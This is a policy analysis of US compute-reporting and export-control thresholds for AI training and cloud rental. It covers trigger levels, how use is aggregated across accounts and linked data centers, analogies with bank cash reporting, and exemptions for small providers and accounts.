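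The AI Diffusion Rule's allowance had a different weakness, because it limited how much computing power a recipient could acquire each year, not how much it could own in total. A recipient that took the full 26.9 million TPP every year and retired no chips would have about 8,500 H100s after five years, enough to perform 10^26 operations in a year. The rule's limits on countries and on the data-center companies the bureau had approved did not have this problem, because they applied to total installed computing power.

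### How high to set the number

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* compares thresholds by how far they are from the largest models of the day. A threshold above the frontier, which the paper puts at 10^26, would cover models whose abilities nobody can predict well. A threshold at the frontier, 10^25, would include models that may already be dangerous. A threshold of 10^24 is the most cautious but may burden developers unnecessarily.

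The Bureau of Industry and Security chose 10^26 training operations as the threshold for its export control on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. It gave two reasons. Models trained with fewer operations were already stored all over the world and available from foreign sources, so controlling them would achieve nothing. Government experts also agreed that the next generation, trained with 10^26 operations, would make it significantly easier to do serious harm.

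The first reason doesn't apply to a reporting rule, because a government can learn something useful from a report on a foreign customer's training run even if similar models are available elsewhere. How low a reporting threshold can be set depends mostly on how many reports providers can prepare and officials can read.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives the best available estimate of how many models exceed a given trigger. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10^25 operations, and two had used more than 10^26. Raising the trigger tenfold would therefore have cut the number of models covered by a factor of about fifteen. The European Union's AI Act uses the lower trigger, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that the Act also imposes the more extensive requirements, including model testing.

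Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10^26 the range is 45 to 148, with a median of 81. If the numbers have grown at a steady rate toward those medians, about 60 models have passed 10^25 as of late 2026, and about ten have passed 10^26. These are only rough guesses, but they suggest that a 10^26 threshold no longer covers only one or two exceptional projects.

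The forecast starts from the total computing power devoted to AI, which Kumar and Manning expect to grow about 4.1 times a year. They then divide the part used for training among large and small models in the same proportions as developers did from 2017 to 2023. The growth rate is partly a judgment, because they gave one source's estimate of 3.4 three times as much weight as the historical trend of 6.3. Their database includes only notable models, such as those that are heavily used or expensive, so the counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

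The count of models also differs from the number of reports a rule would produce, because one company may train several models, and many developers own their chips and have no cloud provider to report them. The count includes Chinese models trained in China, which no American provider would see. If a duty on US clouds covers only foreign customers, even a trigger of 10^25 might produce just a handful of reports a year, so the case for starting as high as 10^26 is weaker for providers than for developers.

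### Why a fixed number goes out of date

The size of an average training run has grown four to five times a year over the past decade, according to Kumar and Manning. If the largest run so far took L operations and runs grow by a factor of g each year, then a trigger of T operations will last for

years = log(T / L) / log(g)

A trigger set at ten times the largest training run stays above the largest run for about 20 months if g is 4, and 17 months if g is 5. Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023, took about 5 × 10^25 operations. Executive Order 14110 set its trigger at twice that, so by the formula the largest run would reach it in six months. Growth was slower in practice, and a year and a half after the order only two public models had passed the trigger. Even so, an official who wanted to keep the trigger above ordinary commercial work would have needed to revise it within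 a few years.

Better training methods have the opposite effect. As *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* explains, developers can improve a model with better data, cleverer designs and more efficient algorithms, without using more compute. If such improvements halved the operations needed for a given ability every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026, and a developer could reach it without coming near the trigger. A fixed trigger can therefore cover more and more routine projects while missing models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

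Developers also increasingly train models in stages. If a customer downloads a published model and trains it further on rented machines, the model's total training could exceed 10^26 operations, even though the provider supplied only a small part of them and has no record of the rest. The AI Diffusion Rule exempted modified versions of published models unless the extra training exceeded the higher of 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the training total. A provider could apply the first number using its own records but would need the customer's help with the second. The rule also excluded the collection and curation of training data from the count. It did not specify whether this exclusion covered using one model to write millions of practice problems for another, which can take a great deal of compute.

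Inference means running a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. A model can often do better if it uses more compute on each answer, so training compute has become a poorer guide to what a model can do. Inference also takes up a growing share of AI compute. Kumar and Manning assume that 60 percent of AI compute in 2025 and 2026 goes to inference, research experiments and other uses besides training the models that developers release, rising to 70 percent in 2027 and 2028. A trigger that counts only training runs would not cover most of this work.

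Triggers based on hardware avoid the problem. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) distinguishes limits on training from limits on possessing computing infrastructure, which can run models as well as train them. A cluster trigger or a TPP trigger covers both uses. But these triggers also go out of date as chips improve. It takes 758 H100s to exceed 12 million TPP, but only 253 chips that are three times as powerful. Each new generation of chips brings smaller data centers over the threshold, including some whose owners have never considered themselves large operators.

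A trigger set in dollars would instead loosen over time. As computing gets cheaper, the same sum buys more operations, so a run of a given size eventually falls below the threshold. That would keep the number of reports down without any action by the agency, but it would also let a foreign developer train ever larger models without a report.

### Keeping the number current

One remedy is to tie the trigger to the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning tested a version that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest. The median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with almost no trend, while the number above a fixed trigger grows faster every year. An agency could plan its staffing around such a stable number, though the 90 percent range is wide, from 6 to 35.

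A trigger indexed to the largest training run requires someone to know the size of that run, which developers often keep secret. A single project could also release many others from their reporting duties. If the trigger were one-tenth of the largest run, and that run took 5 × 10^26 operations, reporting would start at 5 × 10^25. A later run of 5 × 10^27 would raise the trigger to 5 × 10^26, and every model between the two triggers would no longer be covered, although none had become safer. Indexing controls the number of reports well, but it relies on risk always staying close to the frontier.

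A schedule fixed in advance avoids the need for secret information. The AI Diffusion Rule had one for data-center companies approved by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Each company could install up to 633 million TPP per country in the first quarter of 2025 (about 40,000 H100s), rising in steps to 5.064 billion by 2027 (about 320,000 H100s). The bureau based the steps on the clusters it expected developers to need, and aimed to keep the limit about 12 months behind those clusters. Companies knew the limits two years ahead, so they could plan their purchases. But the eightfold increase relied on a forecast, and the bureau declined to set figures beyond 2027 because the industry was changing too fast.

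Most of the US rules leave updates to the agency. This is the most flexible arrangement because officials can consider chips, training methods and inference together, and can lower the trigger as well as raise it. The European Union's AI Office has the same power over the threshold in the AI Act. But an agency may also fail to act, as Commerce has with the number missing from its 2024 cloud proposal. Frequent changes are also a burden, because a provider that has built a trigger into its billing software has to revise it each time. A fixed date for reviews, with several months between the announcement and the change, would help with both problems.

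Some critics would rather abandon compute as the measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* cites the researcher Sara Hooker, who questions compute as a proxy for risk and warns that compute thresholds may quickly become obsolete. One alternative is to test what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit software flaws. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* accepts that capabilities are more closely related to risk than compute is, and calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk". It still recommends using compute first, to identify the models that deserve scrutiny, because compute is relatively easy to measure. Capability tests can then show whether a model needs further safety measures.

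That division of labor is nearly unavoidable for a cloud provider. A provider can't test a model that belongs to its customer, and even if it could, it would have to wait until the model was trained, when a report on the training run would be late. A developer can test its own model, so a capability test makes sense as one of a developer's duties.

The AI Diffusion Rule came closest to combining the approaches. Its control on model weights began at 10^26 operations, but it exempted any model trained with fewer operations than would be needed to match the best openly published model on a range of common benchmarks. As published models improved, the effective trigger would have risen without a new rule. The bureau reasoned that nobody would steal a model weaker than one they could download for free. Exporters could classify their own models or ask the bureau to do it.

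That mechanism could only have raised the trigger, so it offered no protection against dangerous models that take less compute. It also needed an official estimate of the operations required to match a given model, and efficient developers might need far fewer. A threshold in chip-hours, weighted by TPP and calculated and published by the agency, would serve providers better. At 16 bits and 40 percent utilization, 10^26 operations come to about 1.1 trillion TPP-hours on any chip. The agency could revise that figure every year as training methods improve, and a provider could check it against its invoices without looking at what its customers run.

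## Counting compute that is split across accounts, sites and companies

Before a provider can compare a customer's invoices with a reporting trigger, it must know which invoices to add together. A customer with three accounts gets three invoices, and each may fall below the trigger even if their total exceeds it. The same can happen when a customer rents compute at two sites or through two subsidiaries. An aggregation rule specifies which accounts, sites and subsidiaries to count together.

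Suppose the trigger is T, and a customer can divide its use among k accounts, sites or providers that the rule treats as separate. The most it can use without setting off the duty is then

k × T

If an operator splits its compute into 10 separately counted parts (k = 10), a trigger of 12 million TPP lets through a total of 120 million. A loose aggregation rule can therefore make a carefully chosen trigger ineffective.

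A rule can also add together too much computing. A university might have 40 laboratories that rent computing separately, each for its own research. If a rule counts them as one customer, the university could have to report even though none of its projects is large, and it would have to find out what all 40 are renting.

### What may have to be added together

| What a rule might add together | What a single provider can see |
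|---|---|
| Accounts of one customer | Nearly everything, if the customer uses the same name and payment details |
| Affiliates under one parent company | Only what customers disclose or public records show |
| Sites of one operator | Everything, unless other companies run machines there too |
| Purchases over time | Its own sales, for as long as it keeps the records |
| Use at different providers | Almost nothing |

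Compute split across accounts is the easiest to count, because most providers already group accounts by customer for billing and discounts. The grouping fails when a customer opens accounts under different names, and a provider that doesn't check identities is unlikely to notice.

Billing systems don't record who owns a customer. US export law, however, has taken a company's parent into account since November 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that exporters need a license to send advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the company itself is somewhere else. Most cloud providers have had less reason to learn how to trace parent companies than chip exporters, who have had three years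 of practice.

An operator knows how much compute each of its own sites supplies, but one building often houses several companies' machines. If two cloud companies each lease a hall in the same building and each supplies 7 million TPP to Chinese customers, the building supplies 14 million, and neither company knows the total. Their landlord may not know it either. Whether the building counts as one data center or two depends on how a rule defines the term.

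A rule that counts purchases over time has to set a period, and customers can exploit its end date. The small-shipment allowance in the AI Diffusion Rule ran by calendar year, so a recipient could have taken one year's full amount in December and the next year's in January. A rolling twelve-month total would have prevented that, though the exporter would have had to recalculate it before every shipment.

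No provider can see how much compute a customer rents elsewhere, so the AI Diffusion Rule had the recipient certify its own total. Certification costs almost nothing, and a recipient that lies can be prosecuted, but the exporter cannot check the figure.

Officials can also avoid the problem by choosing totals that one company already knows. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) caps total shipments of a chip product to China and Macau at half of what goes to customers for use in the United States. A manufacturer that sells its own chips has both figures in its sales records.

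### The 2026 remote-access rule

The total is far harder to establish under the 2026 remote-access rule. A company needs a license to export covered chips, re-export them or transfer them within a country if it knows that they will go into a data center that supplies more than 12 million TPP to covered customers. These are companies that have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent with its headquarters, in Macau or a member of Country Group D:5. That group is the US list of more than 20 countries under arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba.

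The text of the restriction covers data centers "wherever located", so it applies to a Chinese company that rents chips in, for example, Malaysia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes it more narrowly, as a restriction on data centers in the embargoed countries.

According to Morrison Foerster, the covered items include advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory on its own. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an operator can't escape the requirement by not asking who its customers are. Indirect access counts as well as direct access, so the requirement also covers customers who rent through a reseller. The Bureau of Industry and Security will review license applications case by case.

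The bureau's explanation doesn't make clear whether the 12 million TPP trigger applies to each covered customer or to all of them combined. Its summary of the rule refers to significant volumes of compute supplied to "companies" headquartered in the listed countries, but its description of the new control refers to supply to "an entity". If three unrelated covered customers each rent 5 million TPP from a data center, the total of 15 million exceeds the trigger only if the customers are counted together, so a cautious operator will count them that way.

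The bureau advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export controls, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The law firm thinks the rule only narrows that position. Renting a few machines to a Chinese company is still not an export, but supplying chips to a data center that rents out many machines may now require a license.

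A separate part of the rule requires a license, regardless of the amount of compute, to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Chips for companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly.

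### When data centers are linked

The 12 million TPP can be at a single data center or spread across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites whose networks let them pool resources and move work and copy data between sites, so that they operate "as a unified whole".

Earlier US definitions relied on network speed, which is easy to look up but also easy to stay just below. A functional test is harder to get around this way, but it is also harder to apply, because nearly every cloud company with several sites connects them by a network and copies data between them as a backup. If all the features in the definition have to be present, backups alone don't link two sites, but automatically moving customers' work to whichever site has spare chips probably does.

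The test fits AI training better than other uses. Training needs fast links between chips, so a group of isolated sites is worth less to a developer than a single large cluster. Inference needs no such links, so a company can answer its users' questions from three sites that never communicate. The bureau's stated purpose includes running advanced models as well as training them.

The following example assumes an operator with three sites and one covered customer, which rents 5 million TPP (about 316 H100s) at each site. The last row assumes three unrelated operators instead of one.

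| Arrangement | Amounts compared with 12 million TPP | Over the trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| One operator, all three sites linked | 15 million | Yes |
| One operator, two of the sites linked | 10 million and 5 million | No |
| One operator, no sites linked | 5 million, three times | No |
| Three unrelated operators, no sites linked | 5 million, three times | No |

The customer has about 950 H100s in every row. If the sites are linked, the operator has to get a license, cut the customer back by 3 million TPP or separate the sites. Cutting back means losing the rent on about 190 chips, or $3.3 million a year at $2 per chip per hour.

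Crossing the trigger also affects the operator's other customers. The requirement applies to chips bound for a data center that serves covered customers on this scale, and its wording does not limit it to the chips those customers will use. An operator over the trigger may therefore need a license for new chips it wants to rent to a Japanese carmaker. This helps explain Morrison Foerster's advice about separating the machines that serve covered customers.

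If a Chinese customer rents 5 million TPP from each of three unrelated operators, each operator can investigate the customer thoroughly, find that it is Chinese, and correctly conclude that no license is required. Nobody has broken the rule, and only the customer knows that the total is 15 million. The definition of linked data centers, as the law firm gives it, refers to networks and not to owners, so two companies' facilities could in principle be linked. It is less clear how the definition applies when a customer uses its own software to spread work across machines rented from different companies. Many customers use such software for good reasons. An operator could hardly be expected to know about it, and no license is required if the operator doesn't know.

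### Changes after the chips arrive

Because the rule covers later changes of use, an operator can trigger the license requirement without buying anything. The owner or operator of the data center then has to get the license. A company that bought its chips second-hand in 2025 for local customers needs to check again whether a license is required before it rents a large share of them to a Chinese customer.

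Growth is the obvious cause. A covered customer with 11.5 million TPP would reach the trigger by adding 32 H100s, but not by adding 31. Acquisitions and network upgrades are easier to miss. If covered customers already rent 8 million TPP and a Chinese company buys another customer that rents 5 million, the total rises to 13 million on the day of the purchase, even though the machines are being used as before. An upgrade to the network between two sites can have the same effect if it turns them into linked data centers. An annual review of customers would catch these events too late, so the people who approve network changes and those who monitor customers' ownership need to know about the trigger.

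US export rules usually have a de minimis exception for foreign-made goods in which controlled American parts make up only a small share of the value. The limit is generally 25 percent, or 10 percent for some destinations. The exception isn't available for covered chips, which, according to Morrison Foerster, remain covered when built into a foreign product. Few AI servers would have qualified anyway, because the chips usually make up much of a server's value. Losing the exception may matter more for larger products, such as a prefabricated data-center module sold with power and cooling.

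The bureau exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it considers them less of a threat to national security. This spares some very large and mostly harmless users of chips. But the exemption depends on what the chips are doing, which an operator that rents out bare machines often can't see. A customer could use the same chips for recommendations during the day and for training at night. If the customer in the example used 6 million of its 15 million TPP for recommendations, the remaining 9 million would be under the trigger, assuming that exempt use doesn't count toward the total. To verify that split, the operator would rely mainly on the customer's word and whatever the contract lets it inspect.

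If a data center was already over the trigger when the rule took effect and continues past the 90-day deadline without a license, it will "face future export restrictions", which could limit its supply of new chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's assertions about the legal status of such earlier arrangements significant but contestable. The 2009 and 2014 advice supported the operators' position when they signed the contracts.

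Comments are due by January 19, 2027, under docket number BIS-2026-0628, and the 90-day period ends on February 17. An operator has to apply, or start separating its network, before it knows whether the bureau will change the trigger or the definition of linked data centers.

### What the rule costs small operators

Johnson reports that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to issue the rule without first proposing it. The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires an agency to study a rule's effect on small businesses only when it must publish a proposal, so the bureau didn't have to do even the thin analysis of small operators that accompanied the 2024 cloud proposal.

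The arithmetic of the trigger gives them some protection. An operator whose linked sites hold 12 million TPP or less in total can't cross it alone, whoever its customers are. A larger operator can also save itself work by starting with its biggest customers. If its total capacity is C and it has confirmed that customers renting V are not covered, then covered customers can be renting at most

C − V

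The GPU cloud from the earlier examples has about 3,400 H100s, or 54 million TPP. Once it has cleared customers that rent 42 million of that, the remaining customers can't rent more than 12 million in total, even if all of them are Chinese. If a few customers rent most of the chips, the cloud could have to investigate 30 companies instead of 300.

The bureau might not accept this shortcut, because it hasn't clearly limited its demand for due diligence to large customers. The operator would also have to repeat the calculation whenever a cleared customer leaves or changes hands. Still, a sentence in the final rule approving the method would greatly reduce compliance costs without exempting anything the trigger was meant to cover.

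### How banks count cash

American banks have dealt with split transactions for decades. A bank must report to the Treasury when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash. It must add together cash deposits made on the same business day, across all its branches, if it knows they are by or for the same person. It adds up withdrawals separately. The bank should therefore report a customer who deposits $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon.

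A bank doesn't count cash that the customer takes to other banks. Congress addressed this in 1986 by making it a crime to break up transactions to avoid a report, which is called structuring. The offense applies whether the person uses one bank or several, and even if the money is legal. It carries up to five years in prison.

*Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) is an example of structuring across several banks. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Reno casino $160,000 and wanted to pay in cash without a report. He went from bank to bank buying cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each, so no single bank had anything to report. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors hadn't proved that he knew structuring was a crime. Congress removed that requirement within months, and prosecutors now need to prove only that the person knew about the reports and meant to avoid them.

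The Treasury treats affiliates less strictly than the export-control bureau does. Its 2012 guidance tells banks to presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent even if they have the same owner. A bank adds their cash together only if it has reason to think otherwise, for example because the businesses regularly pay each other's bills. A restaurant and a car wash with the same owner don't trigger a report just because their combined cash exceeds the reporting threshold.

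The system has still hurt honest people. Many small shops take in a few thousand dollars in cash a day and deposit it regularly, which can look like structuring. The Internal Revenue Service seized money from some of them without charging the owners with another crime. The agency announced in 2014 that it would generally stop seizing money from legal sources in such cases, and Congress restricted the practice in 2019.

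### What it would take to copy this for compute

A deposit happens at one moment, while a training run may last for months, so a compute rule would need a counting period much longer than a day. It would also need a unit that includes time, such as TPP-hours counted over a rolling twelve months.

Providers would have to identify customers in a way that lets officials match reports with one another. Banks include a Social Security number or passport number in their reports. Companies have no worldwide equivalent, though many have a legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that financial firms use. Officials would also need the ultimate parent company's identifier. Much of this information would come from a know-your-customer (KYC) requirement, which is still only a proposal for American cloud providers.

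Someone would then have to add up the reports, and the level at which providers report would have to be lower than the total that officials care about. If a customer uses more than T in all and rents from k providers, at least one of them must be supplying more than

T / k

because k amounts that are each no larger than T / k can't add up to more than T. To be sure of at least one report on any customer that rents over 12 million TPP from up to five providers, an agency would have to set the reporting level at 2.4 million. That is about 150 H100s, which cost roughly $2.7 million a year to rent at $2 an hour, so ordinary customers would have nothing to fear. One report gives officials only a lead, and they would have to ask other providers for the rest. In the example with three unrelated operators, a reporting level of 4 million TPP would produce three reports, and the agency could find the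 total of 15 million by itself.

All American banks report to the same Treasury office, but many of the data centers in question are in Asia and belong to foreign companies, which have no general duty to report their customers to the U.S. government. The bureau could require such reports as a condition of the licenses it grants, but a data center that stays below the threshold may never need a license. Foreign governments might object to the reports, and customers would, because their use of computing reveals a good deal about their plans.

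An offense like structuring would need little new law, because US export rules already forbid any action taken with the intent to evade them. Intent would be harder to prove, though, because companies often rent from several cloud providers to get a better price, to find enough chips or to keep working if one provider fails, whereas hardly anyone has an innocent reason to make four deposits of $9,000 at four banks in one day. Prosecutors would need evidence of the reason, such as internal messages, and a company in China is mostly beyond their reach. The realistic penalty is losing future access to American chips.

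Copying the offense without the reports would therefore achieve little, because officials would rarely learn that a customer had split its use. The best first step seems to be a certificate from each large customer stating what it rents everywhere and who its parent is. This costs providers very little and gives honest companies a clear question to answer, and a false answer is much easier to prove than an intention to evade. Determined evaders would lie, but they can currently use the three-operator arrangement without lying.

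### Early reactions

Companies have responded quickly to the rule. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article by analysts at the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that suppliers and lenders are holding back from business connected with China. *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of that article on the news site AIAIAI.FYI, puts the AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule at $12.58 billion. It also reports that Nvidia has told partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks have put related loans on hold.

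The $12.58 billion is a poor measure of the burden on honest firms, because some of it is presumably business that the rule was supposed to stop and some is only delayed. Shipments probably halted more because of the license requirement for particular countries than because of the 12 million TPP trigger. But the reaction suggests that suppliers and banks will act before they know exactly where the trigger lies, and even an operator with a few small Chinese customers could lose its financing.

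A few days before the rule came out, SemiAnalysis supported some restrictions in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), but warned that badly designed ones would damage American interests. It also estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total had ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling, that is around a million chips, or 1,400 times the trigger. Those chips are physically in China, so no rule for counting rented compute would have caught them. If the estimate is roughly right, smuggling deserves at least as much attention as linked data centers.

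The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan, responded, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The Treasury also collects the banks' cash reports, so it is a little surprising that the rule adds up compute by network links instead of by customer across providers. Morrison Foerster expects the trigger and the way compute is added up to be central issues for industry, and advises companies to comment on both.

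Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* that many lawmakers consider the export controls too weak and full of loopholes. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced the remote-access bill that has passed the House, argued that the cloud gives China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions. His bill would put control of remote access into law, so a later administration couldn't simply withdraw it. Senators have proposed letting Congress review licenses for chip sales to China and having Commerce track AI chips. Tracking would help against smuggling and show which data centers are large enough to matter. It wouldn't show who is renting the chips, so three operators with 5 million TPP each would still look unremarkable.

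## Carving out small providers, small accounts and ordinary customers

A small web host falls far below a trigger of 12 million TPP. But the customer checks in the 2024 cloud proposal have no trigger, so they would apply even to a host that rents out a dozen servers. Officials need a carve-out to spare that host or its ordinary customers, and they can base it on provider size, account size, type of service or type of customer.

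| Carve-out | Whom it spares | Who could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Small providers | Firms with too few customers to share the set-up cost | Hackers, who would move to the exempt firms |
| Small accounts | Most individuals and small businesses | Hackers, and anyone willing to open many accounts |
| Types of service | Sellers of services that attackers rarely need | Sellers who relabel what they sell |
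| Types of customer | Customers who pose little risk or are already known | Anyone who can pose as one or buy such a customer's account |

### Services inside and outside the 2024 cloud proposal

The 2024 cloud proposal determines which services it covers mainly through its definition of infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The Department of Commerce reads the definition as including content delivery networks, which keep copies of a site's files close to its visitors; proxy services, which relay traffic so that the other side sees the proxy's address instead of the user's; and domain name resolution, which turns a name such as example.com into a server's numerical address. Commerce excludes domain registration, the sale of the name itself, because the seller provides no processing, storage or network.

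These services can help attackers, who might use a proxy to hide where an attack comes from. But they fit the definition badly, because it requires that customers can run software of their own choosing. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition points out that VPN customers, who may count as proxy users, can choose little more than a server location. Some content delivery networks would fit, because they let customers run small programs. Commerce names the three services only in its explanation of the rule, not in the rule's text, so a VPN company would have to guess whether to follow the explanation or the text.

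Excluding domain registration makes sense on cost, because a name often sells for little more than $10 a year and Commerce estimates that one check costs $39. But it leaves a gap, since a criminal who wants to imitate a bank needs a similar domain name as well as a server. The coalition also warns that the rule could still cover registrars as resellers, or because they include domain name resolution with the names they sell.

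BSA (2024), a software trade group whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, also asked Commerce to explicitly exclude software as a service and platform as a service. Software as a service is a finished program that customers use over the internet, such as a payroll system. Platform as a service gives customers the provider's tools for building programs and the machines to run them. BSA argues that the definition already leaves out both because the provider supplies the software, and that attackers can do little harm with either.

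That argument is convincing for payroll software but less so for AI platforms. A customer can upload data to a managed training service and have the provider's tools train a model, without renting a server. In one example from the 2024 cloud proposal, an American company agrees to train a powerful model for a foreign company, and the deal is reportable. If Commerce adopted BSA's wording, a company that sold only managed training might no longer count as an IaaS provider and would then have nothing to report. An exclusion for platforms therefore needs an exception for training large models.

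A carve-out for a particular service works best when the provider can tell from its own price list which service it is selling. A carve-out that depends on what the customer's software does, like the exception for recommender systems in the 2026 remote-access rule, is much harder to apply.

The 2024 cloud proposal also leaves out the foreign subsidiaries of American providers. Several commenters had told Commerce that including them would go beyond the executive order. The exclusion mostly helps large companies, because small hosts seldom have subsidiaries abroad. A large provider could in principle avoid the checks by moving its foreign customers to a subsidiary with its own machines. It would gain less if the subsidiary only resold the parent's services, because the subsidiary would probably count as a foreign reseller, and the parent would have to make sure the subsidiary ran a customer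 identification program (CIP).

### Small providers

The Department of Commerce rejected a size exemption for the 2024 cloud proposal and gave small providers no extra time to comply. It expected to require compliance within one year of publishing a final rule. A provider founded later would have no such period, because it would have to certify its customer identification program (CIP) to Commerce before opening its first foreign account. One year is tight for a small firm if the coalition's member was right that setting one up takes at least a year of engineering work. Giving small providers a second year would be a modest concession, though hackers could move to them during that year.

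Other laws do exempt smaller organizations. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires large developers of advanced AI models to publish safety frameworks and assess catastrophic risks. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also uses a $500 million threshold. Both laws put duties on developers, not on the companies that rent them computers.

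Revenue is easy to check and a good guide to what a company can afford, but not to what it can do with its machines. At $2 per chip-hour, a cloud provider with revenue just under $500 million could be renting out about 28,500 H100s all year. Under the assumptions used earlier, those chips working together could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 100 days. A provider that opened a huge data center this year would also have no revenue from last year to count.

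The European Union bases its threshold on electricity instead. According to the European Commission's *Minimum performance standards EU data centres*, a 2023 directive introduced mandatory public reporting for data centers with a power demand above 500 kilowatts. EUDCA, the European data-center trade association, says the threshold refers to the power demand of the installed computing equipment and that the first reports were due by September 15, 2024. The reports cover energy use and sustainability, so they don't identify customers, but compute reporting rules could easily adopt the same threshold.

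At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, 500 kilowatts is enough for roughly 360 chips, about half the number needed to reach the 12 million TPP trigger. Power use is hard to hide because somebody has to build the connection and pay the bill. But a power threshold doesn't distinguish a building full of ordinary web servers from one full of AI chips. It also doesn't help identify hackers, whose servers might use very little electricity.

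Participation in the European scheme has been poor, at around 36 percent according to the Green Web Foundation's *What we've learned about the sustainability of datacentres in Europe*. The foundation knows of no consequences for operators that didn't report. The percentage compares the reports received with the number that researchers working for the Commission had expected, so its accuracy depends on their estimate. National differences may explain some of the missing reports, since EUDCA notes that each country may write the directive into its own law differently.

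When operators don't have to claim a size exemption, officials can't tell whether one that sends no report is too small to report or is ignoring the law. A one-page statement of size from exempt operators would settle that with little effort. It would be most useful from operators near the cut-off, and very small hosts could reasonably skip it.

### Small accounts and the two aims

A carve-out for small accounts would help more people than one for small providers, because large clouds have millions of small customers too. Whether it is safe depends on what the rule is trying to stop. Suppose that a harmful project needs H dollars' worth of computing, and the rule exempts accounts that spend less than t. Someone who wants to stay exempt has to divide the project among at least

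H / t

accounts. Even at peak speed, a training run of 10^26 operations costs at least $28 million at $2 per chip-hour. If the rule exempts accounts that spend less than $10,000 a year, the developer needs 2,800 of them, all working together as one cluster. At a more realistic speed, it needs 14,000. A provider would surely notice.

A hacker who rents 20 servers for an attack, at $10 a month each for three months, spends $600, which is well under the limit for one exempt account. Lowering the limit to $100 would force the hacker to open seven accounts, which is only a nuisance. A limit low enough to stop the attack would exempt hardly anyone.

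The Internet Infrastructure Coalition nevertheless asked to exempt "mass-market" products, meaning those that providers design, price and advertise for individuals and small or medium-sized businesses. To qualify, a provider would only need terms that let it suspend customers it has reason to believe are breaking the law. This would exempt nearly every small host, but also the cheap servers that hackers rent.

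The coalition answers that checking people who rent servers achieves little, because a criminal can buy a used laptop and connect to open Wi-Fi. It adds that a cloud provider can at least detect and stop abuse on its own machines, which is a good point. But the coalition overlooks why attackers rent American servers. Unlike a laptop in a café, a server in a data center is always connected, has an American address and can be replaced in minutes.

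A lighter check makes more sense for small accounts than no check. BSA wants customers to have access while the provider verifies them, since they might otherwise go to a foreign competitor. The proposed text requires verification before an account opens, but it allows a CIP to set terms for using an account while verification is pending, such as restricted permissions or closer monitoring. Full access during verification would suit a hacker who needs a server only for a day. An account limited to one small server, with no bulk email, would let an honest new customer start work but be of little use to a spammer. Free trials, which the proposal covers, could work the same way.

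BSA asked Commerce to carry out the two executive orders separately, and the differences between them are a strong reason to write two rules. The 2021 order is about people who misuse American servers, while the 2023 order is mostly about customers who train AI models legitimately and whom the government wants to know about. For the training reports, BSA suggested covering only foreign customers with access to a very large amount of compute, such as 10^26 operations. It conceded that this would miss powerful smaller models and include some large projects unrelated to AI.

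SIIA (2024), a trade group for software and information companies, also wanted separate rules for customer checks and training reports, partly because officials and companies had discussed the checks for years but had only begun to discuss the reports. It warned that broad definitions would overwhelm the Bureau of Industry and Security with irrelevant data. On that view, exempting small accounts would help the government as much as the provider.

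A single rule has some advantages. A provider that has already identified its foreign customers can report a large training run with little extra work, and two separate rules might define the same customer differently. But shared definitions would solve that second problem without requiring shared thresholds. The aims have since become separate anyway, because President Trump revoked only the order behind the training reports, and the 2026 remote-access rule now deals with large amounts of compute.

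California nearly enacted a separate rule for large-scale training. The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, was mainly about developers, but one clause covered anyone operating a computing cluster that met the speed and network thresholds in Executive Order 14110. The operator's duties would have begun only when a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model", which initially meant one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices. According to the law firm Foley, the operator would then have had to obtain basic information about the customer and assess whether it intended to use the cluster for such a model.

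The clause exempted both small providers and small accounts. It also applied to customers of any nationality, so operators didn't have to work out which ones were foreign. With so few customers to check, including Americans would have added almost no work.

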